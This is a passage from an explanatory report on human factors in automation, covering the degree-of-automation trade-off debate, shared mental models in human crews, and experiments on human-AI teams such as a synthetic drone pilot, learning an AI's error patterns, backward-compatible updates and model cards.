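To compare systems, researchers need to say what each one automates. A 2000 model by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divides a task into four functions. For the library move, a system could collect information (where the vans are), analyse it (the lift will jam on Saturday), select an action (move the children's room last) and carry it out (book the vans). It could automate any of these while Ruth did the rest.

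Designers can also automate each function to different levels. When selecting an action, the system might give Ruth five schedules to choose from, recommend one, adopt one unless she objects within an hour, or adopt one without asking. In *Designing automation for human use* (2000), Parasuraman describes the model as a framework for deciding what to automate and how far, based primarily on the effects on human performance.

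Many researchers hoped that moderate automation would avoid the worst effects. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes intermediate levels as a way to keep operators involved, improve their awareness and reduce out-of-the-loop problems. Most experiments were small and their results disagreed, so testing this hope required combining them.

### A meta-analysis of 18 experiments

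In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe a meta-analysis that some of them published in 2014, covering 18 experiments. "DOA" stands for degree of automation, which rises when a machine takes over later functions or does more within one function. The meta-analysis found a trade-off that they call the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

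Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so the meta-analysis ranked each experiment's conditions by degree of automation and by result, then calculated how well the two rankings matched. A score of 1 means the result always rose with more automation, and −1 means it always fell.

Automation improved routine performance (an average score of 0.51 across 16 experiments). When it broke down and people had to take over the task, those who had used more automation did worse (−0.34 across nine experiments). Situation awareness also fell (−0.29 across 11). Reported workload fell slightly on average, but results varied, and in two experiments it rose sharply. These averages do not support a safe middle level of automation, because each increase tended to improve routine work somewhat and make performance after a breakdown somewhat worse.

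Performance after a breakdown seemed to drop sharply when the machine began to select actions as well as analyse information. In the six experiments that compared systems on either side of this boundary, the score for routine performance was 0.68 and the score after a breakdown was −0.90. But apparently only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown. The scores are also based on ranks, which ignore the size of a difference, so a small but statistically significant loss counts as much as a severe one. The boundary plausibly matters, because people who choose an action have to understand the situation, but two experiments can't establish this for every kind of work.

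*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) points in a similar direction. Pilots worked with a computer that located and identified targets, and they responded faster on a monitoring task when they kept the final decision to release a weapon than under full automation. In nuclear operations, Hall (2023) found some performance benefits from computer-based procedures that displayed plant indicators but had no embedded controls. Neither result concerns takeover after a breakdown, but both fit the idea of giving people information and letting them act on it.

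### The objection from nuclear control rooms

The meta-analysis drew mostly on students doing laboratory tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, point out that only four of the 18 experiments used other participants, and one of those gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Three of the four measured situation awareness, and none found that it fell with more automation. They accept that the trade-off may hold for simple work that students can learn in a few hours, but doubt that it applies to professionals running a complex plant. However, the three experiments are weak evidence against the trade-off, since one had only six participants.

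*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports evidence from nuclear power simulators, where licensed crews carried out realistic procedures with different degrees of automation. The crews' awareness rose with more automation, although it had been predicted to fall. The expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

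Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, report that in an earlier experiment in a French simulator, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on awareness, workload or performance after a failure. They acknowledge that the lack of effect may be because participants worked alone instead of in crews and did not have to use the automated procedures. In a third study, automation took a simulated reactor from a cold start to half power. The researchers searched the records for signs that operators had lost track, selected 17 probable cases for expert review, and concluded that the expected damage to performance had not occurred.

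Wickens and colleagues reply that the experiment with licensed crews was not a proper test of the trade-off, which concerns what happens when the aid fails or gives bad advice. In the experiment, the automation helped crews follow a procedure for testing the plant's pressure relief system, and it kept working when a valve failed to close. An aid that helps people manage faults might well improve their response to a stuck valve. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, so nobody could compare the aid's benefits with its drawbacks.

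They also object to the measure of awareness. It relied on operators' judgments of how important various plant parameters were, and someone can know that a valve's state is important without knowing whether the valve is open. Jamieson and Skraaning defend the measure on the grounds that it had responded to differences between scenarios in another experiment. Even so, the rise in awareness was only borderline statistically significant (p = 0.05).

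With only eight crews, the experiment could also have missed a real loss of performance. All four scenarios included a stuck valve, so crews may have expected one after the first. The operators reported more out-of-the-loop difficulty when more of the procedure was automated, which fits the trade-off. Jamieson and Skraaning gave more weight to the performance measures, which showed no such effect.

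Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an automation failure. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) argues that a definition can be too narrow or too broad to explain human performance, and uses three aviation events to challenge narrow definitions. Air France 447 is hard to classify because the autopilot disconnected as designed after the speed probes failed. In one sense the automation did not fail, but the pilots lost its help as suddenly as if it had.

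The replies weaken the nuclear evidence but don't make it support the trade-off, and Wickens and colleagues themselves say it is an open question whether the trade-off applies to complex workplaces. The nuclear results are most convincing for the task they tested. A licensed crew already knows the plant and what a written procedure is for, so an aid that works through the steps may help the crew follow events. Sumner had a similar advantage when agents ported his own program. People who receive a new battle plan or an unfamiliar analysis don't have this prior knowledge.

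### From steady control to AI proposals

An AI that proposes a solution has already selected an action, so it is the kind of automation for which the meta-analysis found larger negative effects. Endsley and Kiris's explanation also applies to finished proposals, because reading a schedule or a proof requires fewer decisions than producing one. This is the strongest reason to expect similar effects. The explanation also fits the Mars landing experiment, in which people with background on the conditions were better at rejecting bad recommendations.

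But most of the breakdowns in the meta-analysis were unlike AI mistakes. When an automated controller stops working, the operator has a chance to notice. A flawed notebook or battle plan looks like a good one, so the person first has to discover that something is wrong. The pooled results on takeover are therefore weak evidence of how often people will catch a bad proposal. The experiments that measured whether participants followed wrong advice are more relevant.

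Workload also differs. Bainbridge's operators had long periods with nothing to do, whereas Ruth has thirty schedules to read in an hour. The half-hour limit on attention comes from displays where little happens, so it should not be treated as a limit on reading proposals. The two situations are more alike when nearly every proposal is good, because people may tire of approving them and stop looking for the rare fault.

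Unlike a flight crew, people working with AI can often stop. Ruth can postpone the move for a day and a programmer can leave a change unmerged, but the pilots of Air France 447 could not pause the aircraft while they worked out what had happened. The minutes it took that crew to lose control are therefore a poor guide to how long a programmer has to find a fault, though they are more relevant to battle managers, whose situation keeps changing while they read.

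An autopilot has a fixed set of modes that a pilot can learn, even if they are confusing. An AI system may solve the next problem by a different method, and its developer may replace the model next month. Endsley has extended Bainbridge's ironies of automation to AI, arguing that the more capable and adaptive a system is, the harder it is for people to understand it and recognise its limits. Experience still helps, but a user's mental model of an AI system may go out of date sooner than a pilot's mental model of an autopilot.

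It may not be possible to say how automated such work is. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to rank six realistic nuclear scenarios by how much the automation did, measured by the number and duration of its actions, and found that almost any ranking was possible. An AI agent that searches files, writes a plan and edits code in the same session would be just as hard to place on a single scale. A designer can more usefully ask which decisions the person still makes and whether making them requires understanding the rest of the work.

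Bainbridge's proposal for regular hands-on work transfers to work with AI more easily than any measured effect, because it depends only on the fact that unused skills fade. Ruth could plan one day of the move herself, and before an agent builds the model, an analyst could define how to measure who leaves. This takes up some of the time the AI would save. It is most useful for work that someone will have to change or take over later, and least useful for tasks like the tea rota.

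## How human crews build a shared mental model

The crew of Air France 447 had no shared mental model of the stall. Expert teams, by contrast, can often coordinate without talking. Janis Cannon-Bowers and Eduardo Salas, who worked on team training for the US Navy, had noticed this and wanted to explain it.

In 1989, Kleinman and Serfaty gave pairs of people a task that required them to share resources at different tempos. At the highest tempo, the pairs communicated less but performed just as well, according to Hoeft's *Investigating The Mechanisms That Drive Implicit Coordination In Teams* (2006). In the better teams, people handed over nearly all the resources before their partner asked. Orasanu (1990) found a similar difference between aircraft captains. When the workload was high, good captains talked less and asked for less information, whereas poorer captains did more of both.

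When team members meet each other's needs without being asked, researchers call it *implicit coordination*. It saves time because nobody has to notice a need, ask and wait for the answer. But it only works if the person who acts first correctly guesses what the other needs.

### Four things a crew has to know

Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse proposed in 1993 that expert crews guess correctly because they have shared mental models. They thought each member might have four models: of the equipment, the task, who does what and how members interact, and the particular people on the team. A nurse in an operating theatre may know how a stapler jams, which step follows the incision, who passes instruments to whom, and that this surgeon is slow to ask for help. If the surgeon has compatible knowledge, the nurse can have a second stapler ready before anyone asks for it. Bisbey and colleagues, who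 also use surgery as an example, write that teams whose models are wrong or not shared can miss the first signs of a problem, skip steps and communicate inefficiently.

Later researchers combined the first two models into taskwork and the last two into teamwork. Cannon-Bowers and her co-authors also considered whether a team could share too much and develop groupthink, where members make poor decisions to preserve the group's unity. They concluded that teams without shared models were in more danger. To guard against groupthink, they suggested training members to challenge decisions or giving the team software that suggests alternatives.

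### Fifty-six pairs in a flight simulator

Mathieu, Heffner and colleagues tested the explanation in *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance* (2000). Fifty-six pairs of undergraduates flew simulated combat missions on a personal computer. Each student also filled in grids alone, comparing concepts two at a time. The researchers measured models of the task separately from models of the team, and used a network-analysis program to calculate how similar the partners' answers were.

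Partners with more similar models, of either the task or the team, worked together better and performed better on the missions that followed. Similarity no longer helped predict performance once the researchers controlled for how well partners worked together. This pattern, called *full mediation*, suggests that similarity improves teamwork, which then improves performance. For example, if both partners expect one to attack while the other covers, the second will turn at the right moment, and the pair will shoot down more planes.

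The experiment supports this path but does not prove it. The researchers measured similarity instead of assigning it, so something else, such as general ability, could have made some pairs both more alike and better at the game. With only 56 pairs, they could also have missed a small direct effect of similarity on performance.

### Scoring the agreement between two pilots

*Evaluating shared mental model measures* describes the scoring in detail. Players of a similar flight game rated how related each pair of eight concepts was, from 1 (unrelated) to 7 (highly related). Eight concepts make 28 pairs, but four are enough to show the method and make only six. Suppose two players, Joan and Pete, give the ratings below, and an experienced player rates the same pairs.

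| Pair of concepts | Joan | Pete | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control speed / destroy target | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Control speed / avoid enemy fire | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| Avoid enemy fire / destroy target | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Control speed / protect teammate | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Avoid enemy fire / protect teammate | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Destroy target / protect teammate | 1 | 3 | 7 |

Everyone's ratings average 4. To compare Joan with Pete, we subtract 4 from each rating, multiply the two results in each row and add the products: (3 × 1) + (1 × 3) + 0 + 0 + (−1 × −3) + (−3 × −1) = 12. If Pete had given the same ratings as Joan, the total would have been 20, so their similarity is 12 ÷ 20 = 0.6, on a scale from −1 (opposite patterns) to 1 (the same pattern). This is an ordinary correlation, which has a slightly longer formula when people's ratings vary by different amounts.

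The same calculation with the expert gives −0.3 for Joan and −0.1 for Pete. Joan and Pete agree fairly well with each other, but both are wrong. They see little connection between destroying a target and protecting a teammate, whereas the expert knows that the best way to save a teammate is often to shoot down the plane behind him. When an enemy gets behind Pete, Joan keeps chasing her own target, as Pete expects. The two have predicted each other correctly, but the enemy still shoots Pete down.

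Researchers therefore distinguish the *similarity* of mental models from their *accuracy*, which they usually measure against an expert's ratings. Some shared errors are harmless. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* mentions people who clear a calculator many more times than necessary, which wastes a few seconds but doesn't change the answer. The same review warns that researchers can measure only what they think to ask about. If fuel is missing from the list of concepts, Joan and Pete could disagree completely about when to turn back and still get a high similarity score.

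The choice of question also affects how similar two people's mental models appear. In *Evaluating shared mental model measures*, 96 pairs of students took three tests on the same eight concepts. They completed the relatedness rating, put the concepts in the order they would need them during a mission, and judged how strongly each concept increased or decreased another. Pairs who looked similar on one test often did not on the others. The strongest correlation between any two tests was only 0.26 in size, and the ordering test did not correlate significantly with either of the others.

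The students had only just learned the game, so experienced crews might give more consistent answers. The three tests may also measure different kinds of knowledge. Two people can agree about which parts of a job belong together but disagree about which comes first, and in a fast-moving job, disagreement about the order may be what causes trouble.

### How strongly shared knowledge predicts performance

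*The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) combined 65 studies of all-human teams, including research on shared mental models and on *transactive memory*, in which members have different knowledge but know who knows what. Across 60 correlations from 3,512 teams, the average correlation between team cognition and performance was 0.33, or 0.38 after correcting for imprecise measurement.

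A correlation of 0.38 is moderate but useful. If scores follow a bell curve and we pick two teams at random, the one with better team cognition will perform better about 62 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no link. The correlation also varied considerably between studies. It was higher when someone rated the team's performance (0.44) than when researchers used an objective measure such as targets destroyed (0.31). Raters may have given higher marks to teams that looked well coordinated.

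The correlation with team performance was 0.30 for the similarity of members' mental models and 0.34 for their accuracy, too small a difference to show that either matters more. The correlation was 0.44 for transactive memory, or knowing who knows what, but many of those studies used questionnaires that also asked how well the team coordinated. Studies that measured only whether members had recognised specialities found a correlation of 0.35, so the advantage of transactive memory may be smaller than it first appears.

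DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus expected similar and accurate models to matter most for action teams, such as combat units and sports teams, whose members must coordinate physical actions quickly, but they found the reverse for performance.

| Correlation with performance | Action teams | Project teams | Decision-making teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar or accurate mental models | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
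| Transactive memory | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.30 |

So the link is weakest for the kind of crew that inspired the theory. Action teams with similar or accurate models tended to work together better (0.33), but this carried over less to their results. Programmers and mathematicians who work with an AI for days or weeks are more like project teams, which include engineering and research groups, so the higher figures may be more relevant to them, although this is an inference from teams of people.

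Mathieu and colleagues found that shared knowledge improves performance by improving teamwork, but the meta-analysis suggests this may not be the whole explanation. Team cohesion and the quality of teamwork together explained 11.6 per cent of the differences in performance, and adding team cognition raised this to 18.4 per cent. If shared knowledge affected performance only by improving teamwork, adding it should have made almost no difference. Shared knowledge may also help each person do their own part better, or the measures of teamwork may have missed some of the coordination.

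Combining studies does not solve the problem of measuring team cognition. In a second meta-analysis that year, DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus describe measuring and representing team-level cognition as the "thorn in the side" of this research.

### Planning before the tempo rises

A crew can settle many questions before a mission, when there is time to talk. Two pilots might agree to turn back if fuel falls below a certain level and decide which of them will watch the gauge. During the flight, one reading is then enough for both of them to know what to do, without having to work it out under pressure. Stout, Cannon-Bowers and Salas, in *The Role of Shared Mental Models in Developing Team Situational Awareness*, describe this as turning shared mental models into team situation awareness.

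A 1999 flight-simulation study by Stout and colleagues examined planning, shared mental models and coordination together. According to Hoeft, the better teams provided more information in advance, specifically when the workload was high. The meta-analysis also suggests that planning and shared knowledge are related. Team cognition correlated at 0.43 with processes such as planning and setting goals, compared with 0.29 for coordination and monitoring during the work. But the planning figure comes from only four correlations and 134 teams. The influence also probably runs both ways, because people who already understand a task in the same way should find it easier to plan together.

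Pilots who make the plan together also learn the reasons for it, as Air Force planners do when they build a course of action by hand.

### Learning each other's jobs

In *cross-training*, crew members learn about or practise each other's roles. A navigator who has spent an hour in the pilot's seat knows which figures the pilot needs before a turn, and knows that halfway through the turn is a bad time to send them. This improves the navigator's model of teamwork even if the navigator could not fly the aircraft safely. Researchers have since tried cross-training with people and robots.

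Volpe and colleagues (1996) and Marks and colleagues (2002) studied cross-training. In the earlier study, the better-performing teams volunteered significantly more information, and Hoeft notes that they did so not only when workload was high. That comparison groups teams by performance, so it does not by itself show how much of the difference came from cross-training. Marks and colleagues measured shared knowledge with relatedness ratings like Joan's and Pete's, which lets researchers check whether training brings members' models closer together.

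Members can also learn about each other by training as a group. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus describe research by Moreland and colleagues in which teams that trained together outperformed teams whose members had trained individually. They attribute this to transactive memory, meaning that people who train together learn who is good at what. This may be a more realistic aim for very specialised teams than learning each other's jobs. For example, a surgeon can quickly learn what the anaesthetist is watching and when not to interrupt, without having to learn anaesthesia.

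Crews can keep correcting their models while they work. In two experiments with command-and-control teams, Rasker, Post and Schraagen varied whether members could monitor each other's performance or correct problems as a team. *Effects of two types of intra-team feedback* (2000) reports that both helped, but monitoring helped more. A colleague who sees a mistake can respond to it right away, whereas a later discussion depends on what people remember and choose to bring up.

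### Sending information before anyone asks

Researchers often measure implicit coordination with an *anticipation ratio*, which divides the number of messages or resources that people send by the number of requests. If a navigator sends 12 reports and the pilot makes 4 requests, the ratio is 3. A ratio above 1 means that members "pushed" more information than others "pulled" from them (Butchibabu, 2016). As time pressure increases, teams that switch to implicit coordination work faster than teams that rely on explicit requests. Under a heavy workload, they also tend to make fewer errors.

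In a study of crew training by Entin and Serfaty (1999), members learned to send information before anyone requested it, and the leader gave short periodic updates. The updates help because people can only anticipate a need if they know the current priority. When a captain announces that fuel is now the main concern, the navigator knows to send the distance to the nearest airfield and leave out the weather at the original destination. One brief message to everyone can replace several questions and correct anyone still working from the old plan.

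Entin and Serfaty found higher anticipation ratios in the better-performing teams. But the ratio can be misleading. If the pilot in the example makes two requests instead of four, the ratio doubles from 3 to 6, although the pilot receives no more information. Hoeft recommends looking at requests and unsolicited messages separately. The ratio also doesn't measure how long messages take to understand. Ruth asked for one library schedule and received thirty in an hour, a ratio of 30, but she could follow only six. An expert crew member sends fewer messages than this and chooses when to send them.

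Hoeft counts implicit coordination, in which one person acts without being asked, as successful only if the partner notices the action, interprets it correctly and uses it in a way that improves the team's work. For example, if a navigator sends the right figure while the pilot is too busy to look, the attempt has failed.

### Whether shared models are the cause

The studies of silent crews mostly inferred shared mental models from how people communicated. Hoeft points out that two earlier studies measured both the models and the communication and found no significant link. In Stout and colleagues' study of planning, pairs with more similar models did not send significantly more information in advance. In Waller and colleagues' (2004) study of nuclear control-room crews, the better crews spent less effort collecting information, but this was not significantly related to how they developed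 shared models.

Hoeft then ran an experiment with 60 pairs, who had to exchange information to plan routes for one unmanned aircraft and one ground vehicle. The experiment varied how similar the partners' mental models were and how similar the partners believed them to be. The quality of a person's own mental model of the task predicted who began to coordinate implicitly better than either factor did. This makes sense because someone who understands a job well can often work out what a partner will need, even if the partner sees the job differently.

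Partners' beliefs about whether they agreed still affected how much they talked. They tended to talk more when they thought they agreed but didn't, and when they agreed without realising it, which may have been an attempt to sort out the mismatch. One experiment with 60 pairs can't settle the question, but it suggests that a crew needs knowledge of the work as well as a shared way of thinking. Sharing an AI's assumptions would be a poor substitute for knowing the field when judging its proposals.

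### Shared knowledge or interaction

Nancy Cooke and colleagues make the more basic objection that team cognition lies in how members interact, so researchers should study what members tell each other, when, and how the others respond. A questionnaire that each person fills in alone would miss most of this. The National Academies committee takes the related position that a team's performance cannot be broken down into the performances of its members.

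The two views lead to different predictions. If matching knowledge coordinates a team, similarity scores taken before a mission should predict how well it goes, and a team with matching models should cope for a while when its radio fails. Keeping the same people together should usually help, because their models have more time to converge. If interaction coordinates the team, message patterns during the mission should predict performance better than a questionnaire does, and a radio failure should cause trouble even for people who know the same things. Experience with different partners could then be more useful than a long history with one.

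*Team coordination dynamics* reports an experiment that bears on the last of these predictions. After a first session, people returned to work with either the same team or a different one. The researchers then introduced "roadblocks", unfamiliar changes that disrupted the teams' usual way of coordinating. The mixed teams adapted better than the intact ones, and teams with more stable coordination overcame more roadblocks. A traditional analysis had not revealed the difference in how mixed and intact teams coordinated.

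This is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the knowledge view, in which more time together leads to better-matched models and therefore better coordination. A defender could reply that people who have worked with two teams learn a more general model of teamwork, while people who stay with one team learn the habits of particular colleagues. Researchers would have to measure members' models before and after the change of partners, and record their interactions, to decide between these explanations.

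The evidence supports parts of both views. The meta-analysis found a link between members' knowledge and performance that the interaction view has to explain, and Mathieu's pairs seem to have benefited from similar models because they worked together better. The views differ more on training. Under the knowledge view, a crew would study the same procedures and plan together, while under the interaction view it would practise with changing partners and unexpected disruptions. A crew can do both. If it only studies, it may not discover that two members interpret a procedure differently until they have to carry it out.

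## Teams with an AI as a crew member

Nancy Cooke argues that a team's thinking lies in how its members interact. If so, a computer program could know its own job and still be a poor crew member. Cooke and her colleagues tested this by giving a program one of the three jobs in a simulated drone crew.

### An AI pilot in a drone crew

In the simulation, a crew has up to 40 minutes to photograph 11 or 12 targets. The navigator plans the route and tells the pilot the speed and altitude limits at the next target. The pilot flies the drone and agrees on an altitude and airspeed with the photographer, who sets the camera, takes the picture and tells the other two whether the picture is good. They communicate only by text message, and each depends on information that another has.

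McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018), in *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate*, compared ten teams with an AI pilot, ten with an inexperienced human pilot and ten with an experienced member of the research staff as pilot. Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016), in *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, describe what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Each team flew five missions in a seven-hour session. The staff member followed a script for requesting and passing on information at the right moment.

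The Air Force Research Laboratory built the AI pilot on ACT-R, a software model of human memory, perception and skill. The pilot had about 2,400 if-then rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. It dates from 2016 or earlier, well before today's language models. It had trouble with the many ways people phrase a message, so the researchers gave the navigator and photographer a template for writing to it.

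| Average | AI pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team's mission score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Status updates sent | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

McNeese and colleagues conclude that teams with the AI pilot did as well on whole missions as teams of novices. The AI teams averaged 44 points more, but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.18), and with only ten teams of each type, the experiment could have missed a real difference in either direction. In four of the AI teams' 50 missions, the pilot stopped responding even to clear and timely messages. The researchers replaced those scores with statistical estimates, so the AI teams' average describes crews whose pilot keeps working.

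The AI teams took longer than the novices to get good photographs of the targets, so their efficiency scores were significantly lower. Their mission scores also fell between the first mission and the last, while the expert's teams improved.

The program flew well when it didn't have to work with people. In 120 test runs with simple software partners, it scored 889, better than the average human pilot. With human partners, its score fell to 608 and varied widely between missions. The tests and the experiment may have differed in other ways, but a drop of that size suggests most of the difficulty came from the teamwork.

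### Waiting to be asked

The AI teams showed little of the implicit coordination found in good crews. They sent the fewest status updates and had to repeat requests most often. In the novice teams, questions about other members' status fell from 14.2 to 7.4 over the five missions, as people presumably learned what the others needed. In the AI teams, the number hardly changed (5.5 to 5.8).

Cooke and colleagues describe the AI teams as "pulling" information more than "pushing" it. Their counts only partly support this. The AI teams asked fewer questions about status than the other teams, perhaps because of the template. The shortage of updates is clearer evidence. *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, a 2021 review, also identifies the lack of volunteered information as the most interesting result.

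Suppose the photographer needs to know the drone's altitude to set the camera. If the pilot reports it on the way to the target, she can be ready on arrival. If the pilot waits to be asked, the photographer has to notice that the altitude is missing, type a message and wait for the answer. In an earlier experiment in the same laboratory, people opened text messages an average of 10.5 seconds after a teammate sent them. At that rate, one question and its answer add 21 seconds. Over 11 targets, that is almost four minutes of a 40-minute mission, excluding typing. A program acting as the pilot might open its messages at once, which would halve the delay, but the photographer would still have to realise that she needed to ask.

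The delay spreads because the jobs depend on each other. The photographer can't confirm the picture until she has the altitude, and the pilot doesn't know whether to leave until she confirms it. She also has less attention for the camera while she is checking on the pilot. With several such agents, there are more questions to ask. *Teammates Instead of Tools* describes simulated missions in which one operator controlled four vehicles. The operator's workload exceeded the acceptable limit for most of the mission, and performance suffered particularly when the operator had to communicate.

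Anticipation is harder when something unexpected happens, because members can no longer rely on the usual sequence to know what to send. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review that draws on research with remotely piloted aircraft, reports that teams with an autonomous member score significantly lower on coordinated awareness, and attributes this to agents failing to anticipate and coordinate, especially during unexpected events. In the experiment by Cooke and colleagues, however, the AI teams were not significantly worse than novices at handling surprises such as a new target. The expert's teams had about four times the novices' odds of overcoming a surprise.

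The expert pilot's results are encouraging for designers because one member who asked for and reported information at the right times improved the whole crew, even though the other two were beginners. Some of the gain came from better flying, but much of the script consisted of well-timed messages, which a program could also send. Cooke and colleagues suggest using such a program to train human teams.

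A current language model would handle free text much better than the 2016 pilot, but that would not be enough for it to work out when the photographer needs the altitude. A developer could add a rule for this in the simulation, because the same sequence repeats at every target. For a job like Ruth's library move, nobody could list all the rules in advance.

### Learning where an AI goes wrong

The crew also needs a model of the AI, particularly of when to trust it. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied how people learn this. Online workers played an assembly-line game in which they decided whether objects were defective, with advice from a simulated AI called Marvin. For each object, they could accept Marvin's answer or press a button that computed the right one. They earned 4 cents for accepting a correct answer, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and earned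 nothing for using the button.

Workers had no way to judge the objects themselves, so they could earn more only by learning where Marvin failed. If Marvin is right with probability p, accepting its answer earns an average of 4p − 16(1 − p) = 20p − 16 cents, which is positive only if p is greater than 0.8. If Marvin is right 85 per cent of the time, someone who always accepts earns an average of 1 cent per object, while someone who knows exactly which 15 per cent to reject earns 3.4 cents.

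Workers learned with practice, but often from expensive mistakes. In one game, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. After losing money on a small red circle, one worker began rejecting Marvin's advice on small red circles but still accepted it on small blue ones. Her mental model was accurate for the cases she had seen but too narrow. After several more losses, she worked out that colour was irrelevant, and she made few mistakes in the second half of the game.

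Workers earned more when Marvin's failures followed one rule, such as "red squares", than when they followed two, such as "red squares or small circles". They generally earned less when the objects had more features. The number of possible rules helps explain both results. If each object has three features with two possible values each, there are 12 possible rules that combine two features, and 66 possible pairs of such rules. With five features, there are 40 single rules and 780 pairs. A worker who sees only a few errors has little chance of identifying the right pair.

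Marvin's errors were also easier to learn when they were consistent. In the easiest games, Marvin was always wrong on objects that fitted the rule and always right on the rest. Workers still improved when Marvin was wrong on only 85 or 70 per cent of the objects that fitted the rule. But when Marvin was also wrong on 15 per cent of the other objects, only about half the workers made the best choice, and they hardly improved. Accepting Marvin's advice on those other objects was still right, because it earned 20 × 0.85 − 16 = 1 cent on average. But it lost 16 cents about one time in seven, and a worker could easily take those losses as a sign that accepting was a mistake.

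One AI system can therefore help a team more than another with the same accuracy. *Capturing Humans’ Mental Models of AI* (2023) similarly concludes from research by Bansal and others that an AI that performs well alone can harm the team if people find it unpredictable. Bansal and colleagues recommend that developers sometimes accept slightly lower accuracy in return for errors that users can learn to predict.

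The game made this learning easier than it is in most jobs, because workers found out immediately whether each decision was right and could always get the correct answer for free. The researchers also excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of the workers, so the results describe people who coped relatively well. In the attrition study, by contrast, nobody noticed the label leakage, so nobody could learn to expect it from the agent. *Navigating AI Errors* (July 2026) notes that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI errors.

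### When a better AI makes the team worse

This knowledge can become outdated when a developer updates the system. In a 2019 companion study, *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal and colleagues showed that a more accurate version of an AI can lower the team's performance if it makes errors where the old version was right. Users continue to trust the AI in those cases because doing so used to be safe.

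An example with the game's payoffs and invented accuracy figures shows how this can happen. Suppose 15 of 100 objects are small circles, which the old Marvin always gets wrong, and it always gets the other 85 right. An experienced worker rejects its advice on small circles and accepts the rest, earning 85 × 4 = 340 cents. The new Marvin gets all the small circles right but eight large squares wrong, so its accuracy is 92 per cent, up from 85.

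If the worker keeps her old habits, she still uses the button for small circles and gains nothing from the improvement there. Of the 85 answers she accepts, 77 are now right and eight are wrong. She earns 77 × 4 − 8 × 16 = 180 cents, just over half what she earned before. If she learns the new pattern, she can earn 92 × 4 = 368 cents. But if learning it takes her 100 objects, she earns 160 cents less over those objects than she would have with the old version, and then only 28 cents more per 100 objects. She would need nearly 600 more objects to make up the loss.

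A worker who had accepted everything would immediately earn 240 cents instead of 100. So this update hurts the worker who had learned to recognize when the AI was wrong.

Bansal and colleagues measure an update's *backward compatibility* as the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. In the example, that is 77 out of 85, or about 91 per cent. An update that fixed seven of the small circles and introduced no new errors would also reach 92 per cent accuracy, but its compatibility would be 100 per cent. The experienced worker would still earn 340 cents without changing anything, and more once she noticed that she could now trust the AI on some small circles.

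Developers can train an updated model to avoid new errors in cases where users have learned to trust the old one, though this may reduce accuracy. This is worth considering for a tool that gives the same kind of advice thousands of times, but it is harder to apply to a general-purpose agent whose users each learn to trust it on different tasks. Telling users where the new version is known to be weaker would help in both cases.

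### Reading about an AI or practising with it

A developer can describe an AI's errors to people before they encounter them. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) tested this in three experiments. The descriptions covered particular groups of cases and could include how often the AI was right, common patterns in its behaviour and likely failures. They sometimes improved the team's performance. A warning helps little if the failure is already obvious or the person can't correct the answer. For example, Ruth might read that her system often underestimates loading times and still not know how long the atlas cases will take.

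In *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) compared reading about an AI with practising alongside it. Sixty people each played a game in which they flew one aircraft and a rule-based AI pilot flew another. The two had to find targets, classify them as neutral or hostile, and identify the hostile targets' weapons, which meant flying within range of those weapons. The AI's aircraft could take more damage, so it made sense to send it towards the weapons.

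Twenty participants first read a six-page *model card*, a document that describes how an AI system works and what it is good and bad at. Another 20 flew a practice round with the AI pilot, and the remaining 20 learned only how to give it commands. Everyone then played four rounds of four minutes.

The average scores were almost identical, at 1,287 for the people who had read the card, 1,295 for those who had practised with the AI and 1,275 for the control group. On three questions about what the AI would do next, the first two groups averaged about 1.85 correct answers and the control group averaged 1.50, a difference that could be due to chance.

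The groups did play differently, especially at first. People who had read the card or practised sent the AI to identify weapons more often, and the control group started doing so only in later rounds. Eight of the card readers said they needed a round or two before they could use what they had read. People who had practised were more willing to let the AI set its own priorities, because they had seen what it did. They also reported more effort and frustration.

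The scoring helps explain why a better division of labour did not produce higher scores. Many card readers left all the dangerous work to the AI. This was safe and typically earned about 1,300 points: 600 for the targets and 700 for an undamaged aircraft. To do better, a person had to help with the weapons and finish early, which earned 15 points for each second saved. But each unit of damage took away 70 points, cancelling the gain from finishing almost five seconds earlier, so taking the risk often did not raise the score.

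Participants wanted to know how the AI chose its targets and what it did better than they could, but most found the exact formulas for its priorities too complicated to use during the game. Among those who had read the card or practised, people with a background in AI scored lower on the three questions than people without one (1.45 against 2.11), possibly because they assumed the AI worked like systems they already knew.

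Bowers and colleagues recommend combining a document with structured practice and free experimentation, but they did not test the combination. Their pilot followed fixed rules that a six-page card could cover. A card for a 2026 language-model agent would have to leave out much more, so it would probably matter more for users to practice on their own kind of task and to repeat that practice after an update.

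### Cross-training with a robot

Reading a card changes only the person's mental model. In work published in 2013, Stefanos Nikolaidis and Julie Shah adapted cross-training so that a person and a robot could learn about each other. In their task, the person placed screws and the robot drilled them in. Some people like to place all the screws before the robot starts drilling, while others want it to drill each screw as soon as it is placed.

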